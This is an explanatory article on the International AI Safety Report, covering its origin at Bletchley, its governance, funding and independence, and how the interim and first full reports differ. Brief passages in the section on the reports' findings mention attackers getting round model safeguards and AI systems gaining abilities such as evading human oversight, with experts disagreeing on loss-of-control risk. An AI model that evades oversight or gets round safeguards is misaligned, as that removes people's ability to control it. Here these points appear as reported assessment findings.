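# The International AI Safety Report: how a promise made at Bletchley was kept

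## What governments promised at Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report surveys the scientific evidence on what the most capable artificial intelligence systems can do, what harm they could cause and what might reduce the danger. It is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, including nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, the full report in January 2025, two short updates late in 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

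The report exists because governments promised it at the Bletchley summit in England in November 2023. They made other promises there and at later summits, many of them about how governments and AI companies would behave, and those turned out differently. Comparing the two gives some idea of which international promises about AI are credible. The comparison has to start with the wording, because in some ways governments promised less at Bletchley than their later accounts suggest.

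### The summit and its Declaration

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, convened the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 ministers, officials, company executives, academics and civil society representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tencent, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron did not attend, LBC reported in *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* (2023). Sunak invited China despite some opposition, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power, and China attended.

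On the first day, the governments agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It covers "frontier AI", meaning roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day, plus some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Their joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, sustain it as capabilities grew, and develop policies suited to those risks, with each country doing so in its own way and under its own laws.

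The Declaration is not legally binding. It has no clause on ratification, enforcement or withdrawal, and its main verbs are "affirm", "welcome", "recognise" and "resolve". The governments did not use the word "commit", although the UK government's summary says that the Declaration "committed countries" to further collaboration. Texts from these summits are usually non-binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), for example, records that EU member states approved the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. Several people at Bletchley saw this weakness and suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal basis in due course.

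The promise of a report came a day after the Declaration, in a separate document. The idea behind it had then been public for about two weeks. The Declaration does not mention the report, and the closest it comes is the agenda item about a shared understanding.

### Where the idea came from

On 19 October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an "International Panel on AI Safety" modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. They argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that lawmakers did not understand the technology they were about to regulate. The IPCC gathers what scientists already know and does no fundamental research of its own. They thought an AI panel that likewise kept out of research and policy proposals would avoid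 conflicts of interest and be cheap to run.

Sunak backed the same model a week later. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, he said he would propose a "truly global expert panel", with members nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. The next day, Suleyman and Schmidt followed up with *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), written with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Its design principles were an international membership, a tight focus on safety and security, no regulatory powers, and funding stable enough to guarantee independence. The dates alone do not show who influenced whom.

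Suleyman and colleagues wanted a standing organisation that would evaluate AI regularly, estimate when it would reach technical milestones and help to produce new benchmarks. Governments at Bletchley agreed to only one report, with staff lent by the host country. The role of Sunak's panel also shrank. He had said in his speech that the nominated experts would publish the report, but a week later their job was to advise while Bengio and a group of academics wrote it.

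### The statement of 2 November, term by term

The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the promise in six short paragraphs. It is a statement by the UK, as the summit's chair, and gives the UK's own account of what the other countries agreed. An editor's note at the end lists those countries, without signatures, but the promise is specific enough to check whether it was kept.

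| Term | What would show that someone kept it | Who owed it |
|---|---|---|
| International | Experts from many countries take part | The UK and the countries |
| Independent | No government or company controls the text | The UK and the Chair |
| Inclusive | Writers with a variety of expertise | The Chair |
| Narrow scope | The contents keep to the capabilities and risks of frontier AI | The Chair and writers |
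| Synthesis | The text summarises existing research and names research priorities, with no new studies | The Chair and writers |
| No policy or regulatory recommendations | None in the text | The Chair and writers |
| Expert Advisory Panel | A published list of country representatives | The countries, by nominating |
| Secretariat | Staff in place | The UK |
| Publication before the next AI Safety Summit | The date | The UK and the Chair, by implication |
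| Understanding sustained as capabilities grow | Further editions or updates | Nobody in particular |

Most of these can be checked against the published report and its release date. "Independent" is harder to check because the statement does not define the term or mention funding, although one government was choosing the Chair and supplying the staff. Suleyman and colleagues had treated secure funding as central to independence. Rules of procedure later provided a different safeguard by giving the Chair the final say on the text. "Inclusive" is even vaguer, since the statement calls for "an appropriate number" of academics with "the necessary variety of expertise", and almost any group of authors would fit that description.

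The last promise in the table is the weakest. The statement calls sustaining a shared understanding only an "intention", and it sets no date, number of editions or responsible government. The UK's plans were hardly firmer three months later, when the rules of procedure in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) asked the Secretariat to "explore options" for reports after 2024. On a strict reading, a single report kept the promise, and every later edition went beyond it.

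### Which summit was next?

The deadline was unclear because two meetings could count as the next summit. According to the UK government's summary, South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. In its February 2024 press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK planned for both, with initial findings due before the Korean meeting and a second publication to coincide with the French one.

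The Korean meeting grew into the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, as the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. The French one slipped into the following year: the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives 10 and 11 February 2025, in Paris. So the strict reading of the deadline allowed about six and a half months from Bletchley, and the generous reading more than fifteen. (A pedant could argue that the deadline never fell due, because no later meeting in the series kept the name "AI Safety Summit".)

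The next summit was the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Sources disagree on its dates. NeGD's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), an Indian government page, gives 18 and 19 February, while *Lokmat Times*' *AI Impact Summit* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, gives 16 to 20 February. The longer span is better supported, because News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the public broadcaster, also gives the 20th as the last day. Geneva will host the following summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

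### Who owed what

The countries at Bletchley "agreed to support the development" of the report. The Chair's statement did not oblige them to pay for it, give it data, read it or respond to it. The one concrete duty comes from the closing remarks in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where Sunak said every country had committed to nominate experts. Even "support" may overstate the countries' enthusiasm. In one passage of the UK government's summary, they "welcomed the UK's initiative to deliver" the report, which presents it as a British project that the others approved of. A few pages later, though, digital ministers are "pleased to commit to working together" on it. Ministers used the "welcomed" wording when they reported to Parliament a week after the summit, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

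The UK's commitment was much larger and clearer than those of the other governments. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already commissioned Bengio, and it promised to set up the Secretariat. That left the UK and Bengio with nearly all the work, while the other governments had to do little more than name one person each.

Official descriptions later became grander. In January 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the report delivered on "the mandate of the 30 nations present" at Bletchley. A mandate is much stronger than a welcome, and the figure of 30 also needs explanation.

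### 28, 29 or 30 countries

The Declaration of 1 November lists 28 countries and the EU. The Chair's statement of 2 November adds Mexico, making 29 countries and the EU. By February 2024 the UK was referring to 30 countries and the EU, with New Zealand as the thirtieth country.

New Zealand was on the guest list that the UK updated the day before the summit, but it was not represented there and did not sign the Declaration, as RNZ reported in *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). It joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024. Mexico is not on the guest list but appears in the Chair's statement. The UK drew on the "30 nations that were invited" to assemble the Expert Advisory Panel, according to the panel's membership list, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The membership list includes the 29 countries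 in the Chair's statement and New Zealand. Nominees from the EU, the UN and the OECD bring the total to 33.

"Invited" is therefore accurate, but Kyle's "present" is not, unless he was counting the EU as a nation. Other official figures are even less precise. In May 2024 the UK government (2024) announced research "supported by over 30 nations", then in the next paragraph described a panel from 30. A difference of one country doesn't affect the promise, but the 30 countries in the later documents are those that nominated an adviser, which is a different list from those that agreed to anything at Bletchley.

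### Two kinds of promise

The promise to publish the report was a deliverable pledge, meaning a promise to produce something, such as a report, an institute or a meeting. A conduct pledge is a promise to act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way over time. A smaller group of governments and leading AI companies made a conduct pledge at Bletchley the same afternoon, when they agreed to a plan for testing new models before and after release. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, described the deal as non-binding. Anyone can confirm that the report was published, but to check whether the companies and governments kept to the testing plan, an outsider would have to find out who tested what, and when, for each model.

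A single promise can involve both a deliverable and conduct. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government offered its new AI Safety Institute as its contribution to the testing plan. Opening the institute was a deliverable, and the UK had done it by the end of the summit, but that didn't guarantee the institute would do much testing. Its first task was to be ready to assess the next generation of models, and doing that for every generation is conduct.

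The promise of a report also combines one-time tasks with continuing work. A government can nominate an expert in an afternoon, but useful comments on successive drafts take months of that expert's time. After the first edition, keeping the report current "as capabilities continue to increase" requires funding and staff every year.

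## Who writes the report and who can block it

The Bletchley statement made the UK and Yoshua Bengio responsible for the report but left open who would have the final say over the text. The UK government settled this on 1 February 2024 by publishing the report's "principles and procedures". Bengio, as Chair, decides what the report covers, who writes it and how the final version is worded. Other governments can comment through the experts they nominate, and an expert whose objection is overruled can have it printed. No government can veto the text, not even the UK's, although it pays for the report, employs most of the support staff and appoints the Chair.

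### How a draft becomes a report

As Chair, Bengio starts by picking a Writing Group to draft the text and senior advisers to guide the writers. The Secretariat, the project's staff, handles recruitment and can suggest names, but he makes the choice. The interim report had 16 writers, led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 30.

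The Chair's power to choose the writers may matter more than his power over the text, because he would rarely need to overrule a team that already agreed with him. Bengio has publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI, so the balance of the team matters. The rules call for "a breadth of views", and his senior advisers include people who disagree with one another. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that humans could lose control of advanced AI, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is a well-known critic of such forecasts.

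Each government then nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The nominees' backgrounds vary. In July 2025, China's member was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Switzerland's was a senior official in the economics department and Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Some members also pass on other people's views. Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland, a state research funder, described his role as connecting Ireland's AI experts to the report, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

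The panel has to meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) explains that members first helped shape the interim report's scope and later commented on the full draft. The Secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the edits. Members don't vote at any stage. When they disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat look for a consensus, and if they can't find one, the Chair decides. The members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

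Some official descriptions make the panel sound more powerful than this. The UK government's press release announcing the panel quoted Bengio as promising that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later wrote on the web page for its interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the panel had overseen the work. Bengio and colleagues are more exact in the second edition, where they credit the panel with "technical feedback only". Members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries.

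It is less clear who agreed to these rules. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticised the UK for setting the procedures unilaterally and giving the Chair full editorial control. But in 2025 the UK government described the procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be true. The UK published the rules on the same day it announced the panel, so the members probably had little time to negotiate as a group, but they may well have accepted the UK's draft.

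The rules on the Chair, the panel and disputes were also temporary. They covered only the two versions of the first report, and the UK was meant to review them before publishing another. In July 2025, with work on the second edition under way, the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still presented the original document, along with a statement that dissenting views could appear in the report. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same process for the second edition, except that outside specialists read early drafts before the panel sees a consolidated one. They write that the team uses reviewers' feedback "where appropriate" and do not mention a right to print dissent.

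### Ireland's two objections

One panel member, Seoighe, used that right on the interim report. Both entries on its "Differing views" page, just before the glossary, are Seoighe's.

Seoighe objected first to the tone, which he found "excessively negative". The interim report states that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought readers could still conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

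In his other entry, he asked for future editions to assess what generative AI does to the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory as well as technical approaches to those problems. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which can identify risks before developers build and deploy a system. He called this a significant omission.

One entry asks for less gloom, and the other asks for more kinds of harm to be covered. Neither disputes a scientific finding. An objection that the report overstated the risk of losing control of AI, for example, would have told readers more about where the governments' experts disagree.

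The other 31 members printed nothing, which is only weak evidence that they agreed with the text. The contributors wrote in the interim report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A member might have won a change during drafting, or decided that a footnote wasn't worth the trouble. The right belongs only to the panel, and the rules offer nothing similar to a writer or senior adviser who loses an argument with the Chair.

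Seoighe seems to have got part of what he asked for. In January 2025 he told Silicon Republic that Irish experts had objected to the treatment of fundamental rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed this in later versions. One of those experts, the AI ethicist Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, also joined the project. (Seoighe placed Leavy in the core writing group, but the first full report has Leavy among the senior advisers.)

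The gain may not have lasted. After what he called extensive consultation, Bengio narrowed the scope of the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report now leaves broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy mostly to other assessments. Ireland's nominee could argue against that, but the Chair decides the scope.

Neither the first full report nor the second edition lists a "Differing views" page in its table of contents. The rules also allow dissent in a footnote, so the lack of a page doesn't prove that every member was satisfied. But a government that wanted its objection noticed would be unlikely to put it in a footnote in a report of well over 100 pages. The interim report appears to be the last to have given dissent its own page.

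### What governments can do at the IPCC

Suleyman, Schmidt and Sunak had taken the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as their model. The UK government repeated the comparison in February 2024, saying the report's principles were inspired by best practice at such bodies. Yet the report's procedures leave out the IPCC's best-known feature, government approval of part of the text.

Scientists write the IPCC's long assessments from the peer-reviewed literature. Each assessment also has a short "summary for policymakers", which representatives of the IPCC's 195 member states must approve line by line, as Pouget and colleagues describe. Since the states work by consensus, one determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others agree to reword it. On the AI report's panel, the same delegation could argue its case and, if it lost, ask for a footnote.

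This has a large effect on speed. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, whereas Bengio's team produced the interim report in just over six months. Government approval explains only part of the difference. The climate scientists also have far more literature to assess, and their rules favour peer-reviewed work. Bengio's writers may cite research that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it to be high quality. Much important AI work appears first as a preprint or on a company's website, so a report that excluded such sources would be out of date by the time it was published.

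The first full report shows how quickly a Chair with the final say can act. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note about this to *International AI Safety Report* under his own name before publication. He warned that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments, and also mentioned R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. 195 governments would probably have struggled to agree on such a note within a few weeks.

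Government approval can also weaken what scientists write. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. Pouget and colleagues think the danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, as when authors have to say how likely a future scenario is. Much of the debate about advanced AI involves this kind of uncertainty. The interim report, for instance, found no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might happen. Delegations could negotiate a passage like that line by line for a long time, with little data to settle it.

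In return, the IPCC gets a text that governments have helped to make. A government that has approved every line of a summary will find it awkward to dismiss it later, and its officials have learned the material while negotiating over it. According to Pouget and colleagues, this political buy-in makes it easier for states to build the findings into their policies. Governments are much less committed to the AI report. Most contributed one person's comments, and every edition carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't represent their views, so they can ignore it without contradicting anything they have agreed to.

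Some designs fall in between. The biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, known as IPBES, has member states help set the scope of each assessment and approve the summary, usually with less detailed scrutiny than at the IPCC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes another compromise for a scientific panel at the United Nations. An Advisory Council could change the language of the panel's report, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. The council would aim to approve the final text by consensus and, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. No single country could block a sentence, though a large coalition could rewrite it. If the council had 33 members, like the panel that advises Bengio, an amendment would need 22 votes.

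Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single body could be quick, scientifically independent and politically accepted. They recommended a slower UN process with heavy government involvement, alongside a separate, scientist-led annual report on advanced AI. (Someone named Claire Dennis, which is also the name of the paper's joint first author, was on the Secretariat's staff by January 2025.) The UN has since set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel and the report are not entirely separate, because the UN names Bengio as one of the panel's two co-chairs, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

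### Who pays and who employs the staff

The UK pays for at least the core of the work, mostly through contracts with Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal where Bengio is based. The first contract, worth £200,000, covered the interim report and the first full report. The UK government entered into it on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. The second, worth £720,000, covered the 2025/26 report. DSIT awarded it in May 2025 for work from June 2025 to the end of March 2026. A separate contract with a translation company, which DSIT (2025) valued at £62,820, paid for translating that edition.

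Together these come to about £983,000. The full cost must be higher, because the contracts don't include the pay of the British civil servants in the Secretariat. An official total is hard to find, and none of the contract notices gives one. The known sums are small for a document that governments from 30 countries helped to start. The notices show no other government sharing the bill, and the other countries mainly contribute their nominees' time.

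The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, hosts the Secretariat. Eight of its staff and two people from Mila worked on the first full report. Nine people from the institute and five from Mila worked on the second edition, so the institute's share fell from 80% to 64%.

Mila's larger job is to hire and pay the specialists who write the report, as well as graphic designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor, under the £720,000 contract. DSIT gave Mila the work without a competition. According to its transparency notice, *International Resource* (2025), officials considered it essential that the writers be accountable to Bengio, and thought that only a contract with his own organisation would achieve this.

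That arrangement protects the writers from the government that funds them, since they don't work for it. But it also adds to the power of Bengio, who already has the final say on the text, because the writers have contracts with his institute. A writer who disagreed with him would have no independent employer within the project to turn to, although many of the writers have posts at universities and research groups elsewhere.

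### How independent is it?

When the UK government published the first full report, it wrote that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content", which can't be literally true. The panel exists so that governments' nominees can influence the content, and according to Seoighe, Ireland's nominee did. Companies also commented on the draft, and the government wrote in the same paragraph that the Chair and writers had included reviewers' feedback "where needed".

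It is more plausible that no government or company controls the text. The rules give Bengio the final decision, and he wrote in the forewords to the interim and first full reports that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. But these assurances come from the two parties with the most reason to give them. An outsider would need the drafts and the reviewers' comments to check the assurances properly.

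Crown ownership is probably the smallest worry about the report's independence. The interim report is under Crown copyright and the later editions are labelled "Crown owned", but the UK publishes them all under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text with attribution. The government would therefore struggle to suppress a published edition, and owning it gives ministers no say over the wording.

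The British staff matter more. They advise Bengio on whom to recruit, collate the panel's comments, coordinate the edits and suggest how to make the report suitable for policymakers. Each task gives them a chance to shape the text without overruling anyone. For example, a comment can lose its force when summarised or reach the writers too late. There is no public evidence that the staff have used their position in this way. But DSIT has an unusual number of roles. It pays for the report, houses the Secretariat and appoints the Chair, and its chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, has been the UK's member of the panel since the first full report.

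Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel came from Sony. He then reversed the policy, reasoning that companies drive most of the advances in AI and also research its risks. Fourteen firms reviewed the first full report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eighteen reviewed the second edition, including OpenAI, which had not reviewed the first.

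There is a good case for asking AI companies to comment, because much of the latest information about AI models is proprietary, and Pouget and colleagues had criticised the interim report for having no way to use it. But the conflict of interest that worried Bengio remains, because these companies are now commenting on descriptions of the dangers of their own products. More civil society groups than companies review the same drafts, which offers some balance. The published editions list the companies that reviewed them but not the changes each one requested, so readers can't tell whether a company's comments corrected an error or softened a warning.

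The UK's strongest influence on the report is over whether it continues. Bengio is a "direct Ministerial Appointment", in DSIT's words, and in 2025 the Secretary of State extended his term by 12 months. The contract that paid his writers lasted ten months, which is much less stable than the funding Suleyman and his co-authors had wanted. A minister who disliked the report could decline to renew it instead of fighting over its wording. In January 2025 the government committed to providing the Secretariat only until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". Pouget and colleagues had already suggested three candidates: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. When the second edition came out a year later, the Secretariat was still in the British institute.

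## The interim report and the first full report

At Bletchley the UK promised one report, but three months later the government's rules of procedure described a "first report" in two versions, one due in the second quarter of 2024 and the other in the fourth. The UK probably split the report because South Korea and France both planned to host summits that year.

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024 and the first full report on 29 January 2025. Both cover what general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques could reduce those risks. Some of the conclusions changed a good deal in the eight months between the reports.

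### What the experts believed in May 2024

Bengio had 75 contributors for the interim report: the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, 26 senior advisers, 16 writers and a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila. The report had 132 pages and 861 references.

The interim report describes the AI of early 2024, when the strongest models included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. According to the report, most experts agreed that such models could hold a fluent conversation, write short computer programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. Most also agreed that the models couldn't control a robot to do useful household chores, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely new complex ideas.

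The experts disagreed about how AI would progress. Each year, developers were training the leading models with about four times as much computing power and 2.5 times as much data as the year before. Some experts thought that continuing this growth and refining existing methods would bring rapid progress and fix problems such as unreliability. Others thought that large advances would need new research breakthroughs. The report endorsed neither view and left open whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

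The interim report sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the wide adoption of AI across society. The evidence was strongest for harms that were already happening, such as scams, fake pornographic images of real people and biased decisions, and thin for more dramatic ones. The report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. It also found no strong evidence that AI helped people make biological weapons, since the few available studies hadn't clearly shown that a model made pathogens easier to obtain than an internet search did. There was broad agreement that existing AI systems weren't capable enough to cause humans to lose control of them, but not on whether future systems might be.

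The contributors traced much of their disagreement to different expectations about what people will do. An expert who expects governments and companies to take effective precautions will rate a danger lower than one who doesn't, even if they agree about the technology. More research on AI models would not settle that kind of disagreement.

On the third question, the report found that every technique for reducing the risks had serious limits. Developers mostly checked a model by trying it on sample inputs, which can miss hazards, and they understood little about how their models worked inside. They could train a model to resist misuse, but attackers could usually get around this with low to moderate effort. No technique offered the kind of numerical safety guarantee that engineers expect in some other industries.

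The press noted the lack of agreement, as in Computer Weekly's article *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The UK's rules required the report to set out where experts disagreed and why. But ministers who wanted to know how fast AI would advance got a range that excluded very little.

In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio acknowledged that the short deadline had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the next version to draw on more research, to be more explicit about how convincing each study was, and to take evidence from companies and civil society. He also asked for more on the environment and on the "AI divide", the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the rest.

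### A change of government and a bigger team

The UK held a general election on 4 July 2024, about seven weeks after the interim report came out. Labour replaced the Conservatives, so the government that had made the promise at Bletchley left office before the full report was finished.

The work continued under the Labour government. The UK signed its first contract with Mila six weeks after the election, and Bengio stayed on as Chair. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, had credited the "Bletchley Effect" in her foreword to the interim report. Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, co-wrote a foreword to the full report with Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI. In his letter to the parliamentary committee, Kyle put more weight on economic growth than Donelan had, but he presented the report as fulfilling what countries had agreed under Sunak. This was a fairly easy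 test of whether the promise could outlast the people who made it, because Labour had inherited a cheap project that was already half finished.

The team grew to 96, and most of the new people were writers, whose number rose from 16 to 29. New senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Only the 33 panel members, about a third of the contributors, were nominated by a country or by the UN, EU or OECD. Official publicity misreported this. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* rounded the total up to 100 and described all of them as "put forward by 30 countries" and the three organisations. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) had the right total but also described everyone as a nominee.

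The full report has 298 pages, more than twice as many as the interim report, and 1,366 references. It includes much of what Bengio had asked for. Nineteen civil society groups reviewed the draft alongside the companies. The section on the environment grew from two pages at most to about 11, and the section on the AI divide grew from about one page to four. It is harder to tell whether the writers became more explicit about the quality of each study. Bengio wrote in the foreword that they had worked to improve the scientific rigour of every section, but a reader would have to compare the two versions claim by claim to confirm this.

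### What changed by January 2025

The largest changes concerned hacking and biological weapons, where the interim report had found little evidence of danger. By the time of the full report, researchers had built AI systems that could find and exploit some security flaws on their own. With human help, one such system had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. In tests of planning how to produce biological weapons, an AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. One AI company responded by raising its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

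Those results came from tests, and Bengio and the other contributors noted that even with a good plan, anyone trying to make a weapon would still need substantial resources and expertise. They added that much of the relevant research is classified, which limits what a public report can conclude. On hacking, they couldn't tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Even so, after only eight months, "no strong evidence" was no longer an accurate summary of the biological risk.

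Expectations about computing power rose too. In May the interim report estimated that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models of 2023. In January the full report put the figure at roughly 100 times and extended the projection to 10,000 times by 2030. It also described inference scaling, a newer method in which a finished model uses more computing power on each problem, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, went from being one risk factor among several in the interim report to one of the key findings of the full one.

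The section on loss of control grew from about three pages to ten, but the experts were no closer to agreement. Some thought loss of control implausible within the next several years, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The full report described "modest" progress towards the abilities an AI system would probably need for loss of control to occur, such as evading human oversight, but experts still broadly agreed that existing systems fell short.

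Two additions were aimed more directly at policymakers. One was a section on open-weight models, whose core components anyone can download. The interim report had largely left aside the arguments about them. Outside researchers can study such a model more easily, but its developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous flaw. The full report described wide agreement that a release should be judged by how much risk it would add to that already posed by closed models or other technology.

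The other addition was the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late, because some risks arrive suddenly. The report's example was students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

### The note on o3

A two-page note by Bengio precedes the key findings. It discusses o3, an OpenAI model whose test results arrived after the writers' cut-off of 5 December 2024.

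The results covered some of the hardest tests then in use in programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. On some of them, o3 did better than many human experts, though not all. Bengio wrote that it had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. He probably meant ARC-AGI, the abstract reasoning test on the note's chart.

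Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even speed up, and that inference scaling might overcome some of the limits of earlier models. The method is expensive, but DeepSeek's R1 model suggested that costs could fall quickly. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* cited a comparison from the journal *Nature*, in which an experiment that cost more than $370 with OpenAI's earlier o1 model cost less than $10 with R1. Bengio also thought that researchers needed to understand better how far AI was speeding up AI development.

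OpenAI hadn't released o3, and there was no public information about how the model handled open-ended work outside the tests. Bengio therefore wrote that he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

The team's own risk assessments did not change. Three of the nine key findings, including the one on how fast AI might advance, carry a dagger that refers readers to the note. This was a sensible fix in the time available, but it added one person's reading of the latest evidence to a text by 96 people. Only 55 days passed between the cut-off and publication, and an annual report would often be further behind than that.

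### From "frontier" to "general-purpose"

The UK had promised a report on "frontier AI", but the contributors wrote about "general-purpose AI" instead. They covered only general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, so the scope was almost the same as what the UK had promised.

Both versions of the report leave out the risks of narrow AI, which is built for a single task, although the Bletchley Declaration had covered some narrow AI. In the interim report, Bengio and his colleagues gave a shortage of time as one reason. In the full report, they gave only their other reasons, that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest and that its risks were less well understood. They counted AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because it can do many different tasks within biology, although few people would group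 it with chatbots.

One advantage of the new term is that a model is still general-purpose after a better one comes out, even though it is no longer at the frontier. The writers may have had this in mind, though that is a guess. Politicians kept using "frontier", and Kyle and Chappaz wrote about "frontier AI systems" in their foreword to the full report.

The report's title changed three times, though its subject stayed largely the same. At Bletchley it was called the "State of the Science" report. In February 2024 the UK government announced that it had "re-branded" it as the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The interim report appeared in May as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The full report was titled the *International AI Safety Report*, with the May title as its subtitle. British press releases had used the shorter name since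 February 2024. Anyone checking the promise by looking for a publication called "State of the Science" could wrongly conclude that it never appeared.

### Did the two versions keep the promise?

On most terms of the Bletchley statement, both did.

| Term | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| International | Nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN advised on both versions, and the OECD joined for the second | Kept |
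| Independent | Bengio had the final say on both, but the UK funded the work and supplied most of the support staff | Kept under the rules, though outsiders can't fully check |
| Inclusive | 75 contributors, then 96, with a wide range of expertise. Companies had no say in the interim report | Kept, and more fully by the second version |
| Narrow scope | Both cover only advanced general-purpose AI, but the risks range from biological weapons to copyright | Kept for the type of AI, loosely for the risks |
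| Synthesis of existing research, with research priorities | 861 references, then 1,366. The full report lists six questions that researchers broadly agree need work | Kept |
| No policy or regulatory recommendations | Both disclaim them, but the interim report's conclusion comes close to one | Kept, with one lapse |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Members named in both versions | Kept |
| Secretariat | In place for both | Kept |
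| Publication before the next AI Safety Summit | Interim report four days before Seoul, full report 12 days before Paris | Kept by the interim report, or one summit late if only the full report counts |
| Understanding sustained as capabilities grow | The full report updated the interim one after 257 days | Kept as of January 2025 |

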